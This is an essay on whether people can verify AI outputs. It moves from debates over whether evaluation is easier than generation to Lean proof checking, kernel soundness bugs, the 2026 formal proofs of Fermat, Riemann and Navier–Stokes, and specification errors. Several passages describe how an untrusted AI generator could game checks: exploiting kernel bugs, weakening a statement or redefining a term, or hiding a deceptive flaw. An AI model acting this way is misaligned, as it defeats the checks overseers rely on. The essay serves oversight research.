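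In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, a talk on how people could oversee AI on work too difficult for them to judge unaided, Leike calls "evaluation is easier than generation" a very general principle. For example, a spectator can see who is winning a match without being able to play, and a customer can choose between smartphones without being able to build one. He accepts some exceptions, mostly from cryptography, where encrypting a message is much easier than breaking the encryption. But he thinks the principle holds for academic research, including research on AI alignment.

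Wentworth answered that people notice the cases where checking is easy because those are the ones they can outsource. He argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing it only because reviewers don't have to find every mistake. He expected that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing a mistake carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either, and that delegation only requires a meaningful chance of catching fraud.

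They apply different standards. A manager who delegates a hundred tasks can do well if most of the work is good and she catches enough cheating to discourage it. A certificate has to be right about the particular output being checked, however hard the generator worked to hide a flaw. Wentworth's standard is therefore the right one for certification.

The argument then moved to software security, where Wentworth thinks writing a secure program is easier than verifying that someone else's is secure. Christiano agreed that verifying arbitrary software is much harder, since an attacker can concentrate on hiding one flaw while a defender has to examine everything. But he pointed out that checking a specific reported flaw is usually easy. People could therefore use one AI system to look for flaws in another's work, and check only the flaws it reports. Leike proposes the same for large codebases.

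Christiano asked for an example of a vulnerability that people would struggle to confirm even after someone pointed it out. Wentworth answered that a lack of known examples is very weak evidence that none exist, because people would mostly fail to notice them, and suggested looking at a contest for deliberately obscure C programs. Christiano replied that researchers can look for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to notice, and that in software an attacker can show that a flaw is real by carrying out the attack. He had already looked at some entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out.

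Christiano's reply is convincing for claims that a flaw exists, which resemble the question of whether the panel is dangerous, but it doesn't extend to the claim that no flaws remain. Another commenter noted that people could keep fixing reported problems forever without ever having reason to trust the program. Leike acknowledges in his talk that a person with an AI assistant may miss problems in code unless the assistant is perfect at finding them. Another commenter gave a harder example, a plan that must contain no secretly encoded message. Even if the plan contains none, reading it doesn't show that.

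Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, restates the disagreement more broadly, attributing to Christiano the view that verifying solutions is generally easy. Wentworth thinks that if he researched almost any object in his house, he would find flaws that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. For example, his desk, chair and screen were placed so that he held his neck at an awkward angle. He noticed the pain later and had to work out the cause. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such flaws. Wentworth expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI, because they don't know what to look for there either.

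Several readers objected that he had changed the claim. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, pointed out that "verification is easier than generation" doesn't mean "verification is easy". He didn't much care whether a refrigerator had flaws that buyers missed, unless building a better one from scratch would be easier than spotting its flaws. Mark Xu, a colleague of Christiano's, added that Christiano doesn't think verification is easy in general and thinks it is hard to judge whether a job candidate is any good.

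Checking a product can be much easier than generating it and still be too much work for the person who needs to check it. Suppose designing a good refrigerator takes 10,000 hours and finding out whether a given one is good takes 50. Checking is then 200 times easier than generating, but a shopper with one hour still can't do it. The people responsible for an AI's output therefore need to know how much work checking takes compared with how much they can do, as well as compared with generating.

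Xu also accused Wentworth of sliding from "some properties are hard to verify" to "most important properties are hard to verify". Wentworth replied that he didn't need the stronger claim, because if people's survival depends on a single property of an AI system that they can't verify, verification is the obstacle, however many other properties they can check. His candidates for such a property included whether the system is strategically deceptive and whether it builds another AI. Xu thought developers could learn from the forms of deception they do detect, and could change their training methods or stop producing such systems until they understood them better.

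In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei expects AI to become much better at verifiable tasks than at others, because verifiable tasks are much easier to solve. If he is right, the unsolved tasks will increasingly be the ones that are hard to check. Wentworth similarly argues that any important property that is hard to verify becomes the main bottleneck, since people can outsource the rest.

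Whether this rules out delegating alignment research depends on the kind of research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith argues that some kinds are easier to evaluate than others, and he is most optimistic about automating work that people can evaluate with experiments or formal methods. For example, a machine could check a proof about a training algorithm, but not an argument about what counts as deception.

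### An incompleteness result from 2026

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that safety checks have a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ of zeros and ones, written $K(x)$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits.

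Hasan encodes an input, an AI's output and a safety policy as a single string $x$, and writes $P(x)$ for the statement that the output complies with the policy. The verifier checks proofs in a fixed theory $T$. The theory must be sound, and a program must be able to list its proofs.

The paper assumes that compliant strings are common, meaning that for some constant $d$ and infinitely many lengths $m$, at least $2^{m-d}$ of the $2^m$ strings of length $m$ comply. There are fewer than $2^{m-d}$ programs shorter than $m-d$ bits, so fewer than $2^{m-d}$ strings have a complexity below $m-d$. At least one compliant string of each such length $m$ therefore has a complexity of $m-d$ or more.

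The theorem states that, once $n$ is large enough, $T$ can't prove "$P(x)$ and $K(x)>n$" for any string $x$. If it could, a program could list the proofs of $T$ until it reached one that proved such a statement, then print that $x$. The program would be short, because apart from some fixed instructions it only has to contain the number $n$, and even a million takes only about 20 bits to write down. So $x$ would have low complexity, contradicting the statement $T$ proved. The proof that no program can decide halting used the same trick, a short program that prints something no short program should be able to print.

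Hasan concludes from this that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above a given complexity, but that doesn't follow. The theorem concerns the combined statement that $P(x)$ holds and $x$ has a high complexity. $T$ can't prove the second part, as the mathematician Gregory Chaitin had already shown in 1974, but $P(x)$ on its own may still be easy to prove.

For example, let $P(x)$ mean that $x$ contains an even number of ones. Half of all strings of any given length comply, so the assumption holds and many compliant strings are extremely complex. A checker can still certify them all by counting the ones. A checker can also certify compliance with a minimum stopping distance, one of Hasan's example policies, when the input is complex. A car at 20 metres per second that brakes at once at 5 metres per second squared stops in 40 metres. If the obstacle is 50 metres away, the decision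 to brake is safe, however complex the camera image.

Hasan recommends that AI systems attach a proof to each output. This is good advice, but the theorem doesn't support it. The paper defines verification as the existence of a proof in $T$, so if a compliant output had no such proof, the system could not attach one.

Fixed theories have limits, as in the example of programs that never halt. These limits matter most when people can't choose what to check, such as when they already depend on an old program or a trained neural network and want to know whether it is safe. They matter much less when the generator can design its output to be provable, as with the two valves on one switch. Even then, the best output may not be provable.

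*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that a checker with much less computing power than the generator can't, in general, filter out every harmful output without also blocking harmless ones. A checker that rejects every output without a proof blocks some harmless ones by design.

### Three questions to ask

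Once someone has written a constraint precisely, three questions help to show whether a check can certify that an output meets it.

1. Is the property about one case, or about all cases? A list short enough for a program to go through counts as one case.
2. Can the generator attach a certificate?
3. May the checker refuse an output that it can't settle?

| Claim | One case or all? | Certificate | May the checker refuse? |
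|---|---|---|---|
| This rota gives every nurse eleven hours off | One rota with a short list of shifts | None needed | Yes, and ask for another rota |
| This panel never opens both valves | All $2^{60}$ settings | A proof, if the design allows a short one | Yes, and ask for a simpler design |
| The program a bank has used for ten years never leaks a password | Every possible input | Possibly none | Only if the bank can do without the program |
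| This plan contains no hidden message | Every way of reading the plan | None known | Yes, but it would refuse every plan |

If the answer to the third question is no, the bank must either pay for a new program that someone can prove safe or rely on testing, which covers only the inputs testers try.

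## How a proof checker decides, and what must be trusted

Someone who pays for a program with a proof of safety must be able to trust whatever checks the proof. A proof assistant such as Lean makes this manageable by breaking every proof into steps small enough for a short program, the kernel, to check.

### One acceptance, step by step

Take the panel with two valves again. Suppose valve A opens when switches 1 and 2 are both up, and valve B opens when switch 1 is down and switch 3 is up. In Lean, the claim that the valves never open together takes three lines, and its proof takes two more:

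```lean
def OpenA (up : Nat → Prop) : Prop := up 1 ∧ up 2
def OpenB (up : Nat → Prop) : Prop := ¬ up 1 ∧ up 3

theorem never_both (up : Nat → Prop) : ¬ (OpenA up ∧ OpenB up) := by
  intro h
  exact h.2.1 h.1.1
```

Here `up 1` means that switch 1 is up, `∧` means "and", and `¬` means "not". The first two lines define when each valve is open. The theorem states that, for any setting of the switches, the valves are not both open. The people who commission the panel write this part, and the generator supplies the proof that follows `by`.

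The proof assumes that both valves are open (`h`). Valve A is open, so switch 1 is up (`h.1.1`). Valve B is open, so switch 1 is not up (`h.2.1`). These contradict each other, so the valves cannot both be open.

`intro` and `exact` are tactics, which are small programs that build proofs. Lean runs them to produce a single expression with every step spelled out, here `fun h => h.right.left h.left.left`. In a longer proof, one tactic may run for minutes and produce thousands of steps. Nobody has to trust the tactics, because the kernel checks the expression they produce.

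In Lean's logic, a statement is a type and a proof is an expression of that type, much as 7 is an expression of the type "whole number". To check a proof, the kernel works out the type of the expression and compares it with the statement:

1. `h` has the type `OpenA up ∧ OpenB up`, because that is the assumption.
2. `h.left` therefore has the type `OpenA up`. The kernel replaces `OpenA` with its definition and finds that `h.left.left` has the type `up 1`.
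3. In the same way, `h.right.left` has the type `¬ up 1`. In Lean this is short for `up 1 → False`, a function that turns a proof of `up 1` into a proof of `False`.
4. Applying that function to `h.left.left` gives a proof of `False`.
5. The whole expression therefore turns any proof that both valves are open into a proof of `False`. That is exactly the type the theorem states, so the kernel accepts.

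If the generator had written `h.2.2 h.1.1`, the kernel would have rejected the proof, even though the theorem is true. `h.2.2` has the type `up 3`, which isn't a function, so it can't be applied to `h.1.1`.

The kernel never tried a single setting of the switches. The proof covers all $2^{60}$ of them because `up` can be any setting.

This theorem needs no axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean uses three. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection that isn't empty, without a rule for picking it. `Quot.sound` lets people treat related things as equal, as when 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same number.

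### Code that carries its own proof

The idea of sending a proof with an untrusted product dates from the 1990s. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed proof-carrying code as a way to run untrusted software safely. One of their examples was the packet filter, a small program that a user installs inside an operating system to select certain network traffic. A faulty filter could crash the machine or read other people's data.

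In this scheme, the operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a filter may read the packet but no other private data. The filter's author sends the machine code with a proof that it obeys the policy. The operating system works out from the code and the policy what must be proved, then checks the proof. If the proof passes, the filter can run at full speed without run-time checks.

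An attacker gains nothing by altering the code in transit. The operating system would work out a new statement from the altered code, and the old proof would normally fail to prove it. If the old proof still worked, the altered code would also be safe.

The author can't swap in an easier statement either, because the operating system derives the statement itself. Lean has no such built-in protection. It checks whatever statement is in the file, so the people who want the guarantee must make sure it is the one they want proved.

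### The trusted base, layer by layer

When the kernel accepts a proof, the acceptance is only as good as everything in this table:

| Layer | What a fault would do | How people reduce the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Statement and definitions | The kernel certifies a different claim from the one people meant | Read them, and compare them with a version someone else wrote |
| Axioms | One false axiom can make any statement provable | List every axiom the proof uses |
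| Kernel | An invalid step gets through | Keep the kernel small, and use several |
| Software around the kernel | Lean reports an acceptance that the kernel never gave | Export the proof and check it again in a separate program |
| Compiler | A correct kernel becomes a faulty program | Use kernels in different programming languages |
| Hardware | A memory error changes the verdict | Repeat the check on other machines |

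The table omits the generator and the tactics because neither has to be trusted. A dishonest generator can do harm only by exploiting a fault in one of the layers listed there.

The command `#print axioms never_both` lists every axiom behind the theorem, and here the list is empty. The list matters because a generated proof can assume what it was supposed to prove. A collection of open problems by the American Institute of Mathematics includes the line `theorem riemann_hypothesis : RiemannHypothesis := by sorry`, where `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. Lean processes the line with a warning, and anyone could then build further theorems on it.

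noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* lists this among the things that the kernel doesn't cover, along with added axioms and tactics such as `native_decide`, which relies on the compiler for part of the proof. Lean records all of these as extra axioms, so the audit reveals them.

An audit doesn't detect a changed statement. Suppose the generator redefines `OpenB` so that valve B never opens. The theorem reads the same, the new proof is valid, and it uses no axioms. A tool named comparator can catch this. People write the statement and its definitions in a reference file, and comparator confirms that the generator proved that statement using only permitted axioms. It also replays the proof through the kernel. The reference file does the same job as Philipp's frozen specifications.

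Ideally, someone with no stake in the result writes the reference file before the proof exists. Even then, a person has to judge whether the formal statement means what people think it means, and mistranslations occur.

Comparator also helps because a Lean file can contain programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious program can interfere with the process that checks the file. The tick marks in an editor are therefore weak evidence that a proof is valid. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a nonsensical proof of the theorem that gets all its ticks through a fault outside the kernel.

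### The kernel bug of July 2026

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an invalid proof, produced with AI assistance, that the Collatz conjecture is false, meaning that the program in the Collatz problem never reaches 1 from some starting number. The proof contained no placeholders, but it exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which accepted it. A week-old copy of nanoda, a separate kernel written in Rust, also accepted it.

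Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* quotes the Lean developers' account. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's proof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. Every statement follows from `False`, so a kernel that accepts such a proof can be made to accept a proof of any statement. The developers posted a fix an hour later. They described the bug as a mistake in the program, not in the logic it implements.

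Nanoda accepted the proof because of a bug unrelated to the one in Lean's kernel. Jeremy Chen had reported this bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week earlier. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs. The latest version of nanoda would have rejected the proof, so the second kernel helped only people who kept it up to date.

Lean's release notes of 28 July (Lean, 2026) confirm that the bug worked even against people who used comparator, which makes sense because comparator relied on the same kernel. The notes advise anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

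A small kernel can still contain a serious bug. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. AI models are now helping people find these bugs. Less than a week earlier, Lean had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though that one didn't affect comparator. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the July fix, suggested that two people found bugs in the two kernels at about the same time because AI models had become strong enough to find them.

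An AI system that can find a kernel bug for a researcher could also find one to get a false claim certified. A disproof of the Collatz conjecture would attract scrutiny, but a false proof that a company's software never leaks passwords might not, and the people relying on it would have no obvious reason to check it again.

Lean's developers made several more corrections to the kernel in version 4.33.0, released on 10 August. One closed another soundness bug that affected comparator's users, and others made the kernel check more of its own assumptions. The developers also promised to invest in testing and in more independently written kernels.

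### What several kernels can and cannot catch

If every kernel must accept a proof, a bad proof passes only when all of them wrongly accept it. This is less likely when the kernels were written separately and in different languages, because their programmers tend to make different mistakes. If two kernels each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of accepting a certain bad proof, the chance that both would accept it would be one in a million.

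An untrusted generator can undermine that calculation, because it can search for a proof that triggers a different bug in each kernel. Kumar's proof shows this is possible. Each extra kernel makes the search harder, because the generator must find another bug and combine it with the others.

Lean's developers encourage people to write kernels. In slides from June 2026, they list versions in C++, Rust and Lean itself, and point out that disagreements between kernels expose bugs. A public website, the Lean Kernel Arena, runs submitted kernels on a shared set of test proofs. On 28 November 2026 the site showed results for 36 entries, including one in COBOL and one in TeX, a typesetting language. The tests included 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. Lean's official kernel judged all of them correctly, while several newer kernels accepted at least one invalid proof.

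Passing the arena's tests is good evidence but not a guarantee, since a kernel that rejects 97 invalid proofs may still accept another. Some of the 36 entries are variants of the same program, so they aren't independent checks. Kernels can also share bugs through a shared design. Lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean, had the same July bug as the official one because its author had copied that part of the official design.

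Two kernels, con-leche and con-ron, have stronger support. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Instead of trusting that a programmer was careful, we then trust another proof, which needs its own checker and assumptions. Some assumption always remains, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Both kernels also did not accept some of the arena's valid proofs, but that kind of incompleteness is acceptable in a safety check.

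Checking a proof with more kernels doesn't catch a mistake in the statement. If someone described a panel's wiring incorrectly, every kernel would still accept a valid proof about the panel as described. More kernels also can't catch an error in Lean's logic, which they all implement, or a fault in the program that exports the proof if they all read the same file.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a gap that took him about a year to fix. He published the proof in 1995. In August 2026 a team of AI agents running Anthropic's Claude translated a simplified version of his argument into Lean.

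Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes an eleven-day run that produced about 13 million lines, more than five times the size of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Mathematicians had expected the formalization to take years. People set some priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem. The agents wrote everything else, including 29,511 intermediate theorems and all the definitions those theorems needed.

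Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to trust the result. If an intermediate theorem is false, the agents can't prove it. If it is true but too weak, the proof that depends on it will fail. Odd intermediate definitions don't matter, because the final statement mentions only whole numbers, addition and powers.

One agent approved a false lemma during the run, and another agent then computed a counterexample. Catching the error early saved the team from trying to prove the lemma. If nobody had noticed, a sound kernel would still have rejected any supposed proof of it.

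The intermediate theorems are less trustworthy as results in their own right. Claude proved the deep theorems behind Wiles's proof only in the special cases this argument needs, and the project's documentation warns against citing them as formal versions of the general theorems.

The agents used a platform named Prove2Me, which checks each theorem separately and takes the theorems it depends on as given. This lets many agents work at once, but a theorem marked "proved" on the platform may not have a complete proof. For example, two theorems that each relied on the other would both pass, although neither had been proved. An end-to-end check therefore took several more steps. When the platform marked the final theorem as proved, a Claude agent told the project's readers that the accurate description was "proved on prove2me, pending the independent re-check".

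The team then recompiled all 29,511 theorems outside the platform and built them as one Lean project. The build fails unless the final theorem depends on exactly the three standard axioms. It also derives Mathlib's own statement of the theorem from the version people wrote for the run. Comparator replayed the whole proof and confirmed that the statement matched a reference file. Nanoda, slightly modified for speed, also accepted the proof.

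Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who leads a separate human project to formalise the theorem, reviewed the result. Anthropic quotes him as saying that it proves the theorem "with no assumptions other than the axioms of mathematics".

The proof is hard to maintain, though. A full build takes nearly six hours on a machine with 96 processor cores. When the team moved from Lean 4.30 to 4.33, 5,672 of the files needed individual repair.

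### The Riemann Hypothesis

Wiles's proof had already convinced mathematicians that Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but they had no earlier proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. Alpöge published a four-page note and a set of Lean files, but no full proof written for people to read. He said Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end and that he still had to understand the argument properly. The case for the proof therefore depended almost entirely on the Lean files and the software that checked them.

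The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities issued a joint statement saying they had "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean Focused Research Organization, the non-profit that develops Lean, endorsed the statement. According to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, the communities had confirmed that the formal statement of the problem was right, that the code compiled, that the theorem proved was the expected one, and that the proof was valid.

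The reference statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. They also used their definitions to prove a classical theorem about prime numbers, which is some evidence that the definitions are right. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement and not a weaker one.

The checkers also exported the proof as plain data that can't run code, so a malicious program in the original files could not affect the result. They then ran several kernels on this export, including con-leche and con-ron.

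*黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, compiled all 175,187 files himself and found that the five main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. These theorems include a version of the Riemann hypothesis for a wider family of functions.

Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that serious work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis began on 6 October and took about six weeks. Nanoda checked the result in under 28 minutes, and con-leche took a little over three. Lean4lean at first stopped on five files because they exceeded its limit on computation, but accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit. He also used the theorem to prove other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which tests whether the formal statement means what it should.

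Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two much shorter versions of the proof on 25 November, again with Claude's help. The original has more than 17 million lines. One new version has about 300,000 and is meant to be readable, and the other has about 76,000. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, finished checking the shortest version the next day and found no errors. Alpöge also admitted that he had been joking when he said a written proof would run to 250,000 pages.

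Rubinstein is writing an explanation of the argument for mathematicians. A draft from 22 November was 265 pages long and still lacked readable proofs of several intermediate results.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann Hypothesis, had not decided by early December whether to award the prize. Its rules require publication, a two-year wait and general acceptance by mathematicians. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that "the rules of the prize were drawn up in a pre-AI era", as International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, was excited that someone had solved the problem but found it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI.

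Maynard's disappointment is reasonable, because mathematicians want to know why the hypothesis is true and a kernel's acceptance doesn't explain that. But the check was never meant to supply an explanation, and people who want to know whether an AI's program is safe can often do without one, provided that the proved statement covers what they care about.

### Proving where an output came from

The Riemann proof would be just as valid if nobody knew who or what wrote it. Other certificates establish where an output came from without checking its content. For example, FlashProve, a system from November 2026, proves which model produced a reply.

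This is useful to a customer who pays for a large model and suspects the provider is secretly using a cheaper one. It would also help a hospital that has tested one model and wants to be sure its staff are getting replies from that model. But if the approved model recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug, the certificate is still valid, because it proves only that the reply came from that model.

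## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

A proof checker can work perfectly and still certify the wrong claim, because it checks only whether a proof establishes a formal statement. It can't check whether that statement says what people meant.

Suppose a customer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers, and asks for a proof that "the output is in order". A generator can satisfy the request like this:

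```lean
def lazySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []

theorem lazySort_in_order (xs : List Nat) :
    (lazySort xs).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) := List.Pairwise.nil
```

The program throws away its input and returns the empty list. The theorem states that each number in the output is no larger than any number after it. An empty list has no numbers that could break this rule, so the proof is valid and the kernel correctly accepts it.

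Adding "and contains the same items" rules out the empty list but leaves unclear whether repeats count. If they don't, 1, 3 is an acceptable output for the input 3, 1, 3. The full specification requires the output to contain each number exactly as often as the input does. *ProofStudio* (Nagashima, 2026) uses sorting as a teaching example to distinguish verification, which establishes that a statement follows from its assumptions, from validation, which checks whether the statement captures the intended requirement.

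A better checker could not take over validation, the task of judging whether a specification says what was meant. Suppose two customers both submit the specification "the output is in order". One wants her own list sorted, while the other needs any ordered list to test a program that reads such lists. If the output is the empty list in both cases, the checker receives identical files and must return the same verdict, which will be wrong for one of them.

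### A missing condition can stay hidden

The water tank must contain between 20 and 90 m³ at the end of each hour. Suppose that in a heatwave the operators drop the cost limit of 85 and ask only for a safe pumping schedule. The person writing the new specification limits the level at the end of the third hour but forgets the first two. The schedule (0, 20, 40) leaves 20 m³ after the first hour, 10 after the second and 20 after the third. The checker accepts it, although the level after the second hour is half the required minimum.

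The same omission would have done no harm while the cost limit applied. The pump has to add at least 60 m³ in total, so any schedule that costs 85 or less satisfies

$$x_1-x_2 \;=\; 2(x_1+x_2+x_3)-(x_1+3x_2+2x_3)\;\ge\;2\times 60-85\;=\;35.$$

The pump therefore adds at least 35 m³ in the first hour, which leaves at least 25 m³ at the end of the second. The operators could have inspected every schedule accepted under the old budget without finding a bad one. The checker could accept a bad schedule only after someone changed the budget, which is a separate rule.

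### Other ways a statement goes wrong

A mistaken assumption can make a theorem empty. Suppose a theorem about the pump's control program assumes that customers use at least 10 m³ a minute and at most 30 m³ an hour, when the writer meant at least 10 m³ an hour. Ten m³ a minute is 600 m³ an hour, so no level of use can meet both assumptions. The theorem therefore holds for every control program, including one that never turns the pump on.

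A formal definition can differ from a term's ordinary meaning. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so Lean calculates 20 − 30 as 0. If someone writes the tank's level as a natural number and requires it to be at least 0, every schedule passes, including those that would need water the tank doesn't have. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a subtler case, in which $n$ is defined as the smallest natural number that isn't the sum of two natural numbers. No such number exists, because every natural number is the sum of itself and 0. But Lean's function for the smallest member of a collection returns 0 if the collection is empty, so Lean accepts the definition, and statements about $1/(n+1)$ can be proved in it.

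The formal model of a program can also be simpler than the program. To search a long sorted list, a program often adds two positions and halves the sum to find the middle. If the proof treats positions as natural numbers, which have no upper limit, the sum is always right. In Java, an ordinary integer can't exceed 2,147,483,647, so adding positions 1,500,000,000 and 1,600,000,000 gives about −1.2 billion. The program then looks for an item at a negative position, even though the theorem is still true of the model.

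All these errors are dangerous because they make the claim easier to prove. An error that makes a statement false is at least easier to notice, because nobody can prove the statement. Donaldson describes how a subtle flaw in a definition can make a result untrue as stated and force major repairs to a proof. Those repairs take time, but the flaw misleads nobody. An error that weakens the statement allows a proof sooner than expected, and a generator that tries many routes will tend to find the easy one.

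### The Navier–Stokes proof

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. The problem asks whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, with its velocity becoming infinite in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that it can, and links to a written proof and a formalisation in Lean.

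Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?* reports that about 10,000 AI agents working at once reached a proof in 88 hours, then took another 17 to formalise and check it. The Clay Institute would accept a proof of any one of four statements as a solution, and OpenAI claims to have proved two of them, C and D. Both allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so proving them doesn't show that an unforced fluid can break down, though someone who read only the headlines could easily think it does.

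The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery* says that Lean verification "effectively guarantees" the proof's correctness. But there are two proofs, one in Lean and one in a 166-page paper, and Lean has checked only the Lean proof.

Bastounis and colleagues show that a formal proof can differ from the argument it was meant to translate. They took the true claim that $x^3-x^2-x+1\ge 0$ whenever $x\ge -1$ and wrote a flawed proof that factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. At $x=0$ this product is −1, while the expression equals 1. They then asked GPT-6 Astra to write the argument as a Lean proof. The model found the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and returned a valid proof. Anyone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was right.

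When an AI system revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, the reasoning can drift from the original proof, because nothing in that process tests whether the two still match. If the original proof contains a mistake that can't be repaired, the system can succeed only by finding another proof.

Bastounis and colleagues allege two mismatches of this kind in OpenAI's work. The first concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which bounds the size of a function and its derivatives after a certain operation $N$ has been undone. If $m$ is the number of derivatives to control, the paper and the closest Lean theorem claim respectively

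$$\|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le C_m\|F\|_{C^{m+4}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|N^{-1}F\|_{C^m}\le K_m\|F\|_{C^{m+5}}.$$

The bound proved in Lean requires five extra derivatives of $F$ where the paper's requires four, so it is weaker and follows from the paper's. The difference arises because both proofs sum infinitely many terms, and the Lean proof makes them shrink faster than necessary.

The second mismatch is in equation 10.19, a bound on the pressure. The Lean version includes an extra quantity that measures how steeply the velocity changes, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues say that the two bounds are hard to compare.

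They say they make no claim about whether the written proof is correct, and accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the code accurately reflects a solution to the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

This reply is plausible. If it is true, we can trust the theorem as far as we trust its Lean statement. The paper still needs ordinary refereeing, which will take time. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believe the proof is technically correct but find the paper very hard to read. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University, said it "is not written for humans".

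The same gap could matter for software. Suppose a generator supplies a program, a valid proof that it never leaks a password, and an English explanation of why it is safe. The explanation may give reasons the proof doesn't use. The program is still safe, but an engineer who relies on the explanation when changing the program could remove the part that kept it safe.

### The October manuscripts

On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 more mathematical manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation of an unreleased model on roughly 4,000 problems. About 42% of the main results came with Lean formalisations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), and OpenAI warned that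 some of the others might contain errors.

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated the central argument of one and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to repair proofs, correct claims or clarify hypotheses.

thezvi, in *New Math from OpenAI*, says that the three withdrawn manuscripts belonged to a group without Lean proofs. A kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign. It would not have objected to a claim that was true but different from the one in the manuscript, so readers of the formalised results still have to compare each Lean statement with the prose.

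Few people can do that for hundreds of papers. Kevin Buzzard, who reviewed the Fermat formalisation, looked at thirty of the manuscripts in number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one of the thirty had a Lean proof. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first.

### How well AI systems write specifications

A formal specification is sound if it excludes every output people would reject, and complete if it allows every output they would accept. "The output is in order" is complete for sorting but not sound. On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of programming tasks in Lean, the best model wrote specifications that were both sound and complete for 51.0% of the tasks. Models have improved greatly since, so the figure is a poor guide to current systems.

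A larger attempt in spring 2026 went badly. Meta announced that AI systems had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing 45,000 declarations that Lean accepted. Bastounis and colleagues quote several Lean users who read some of these declarations. Meta reported that the translation covered 56% of the target statements in one of the books, but Jack McCarthy replied that he couldn't find a single one without a fatal error. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry translation and reported that the parts it had proved seemed to be exactly those already in Mathlib.

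Meta had tested whether the translations were faithful, but mainly by asking other AI systems. The users who checked the translations looked at only parts of the collection, so their results don't give an error rate for all 26 books. But they do show that Lean can accept a large share of statements even when very few are correct.

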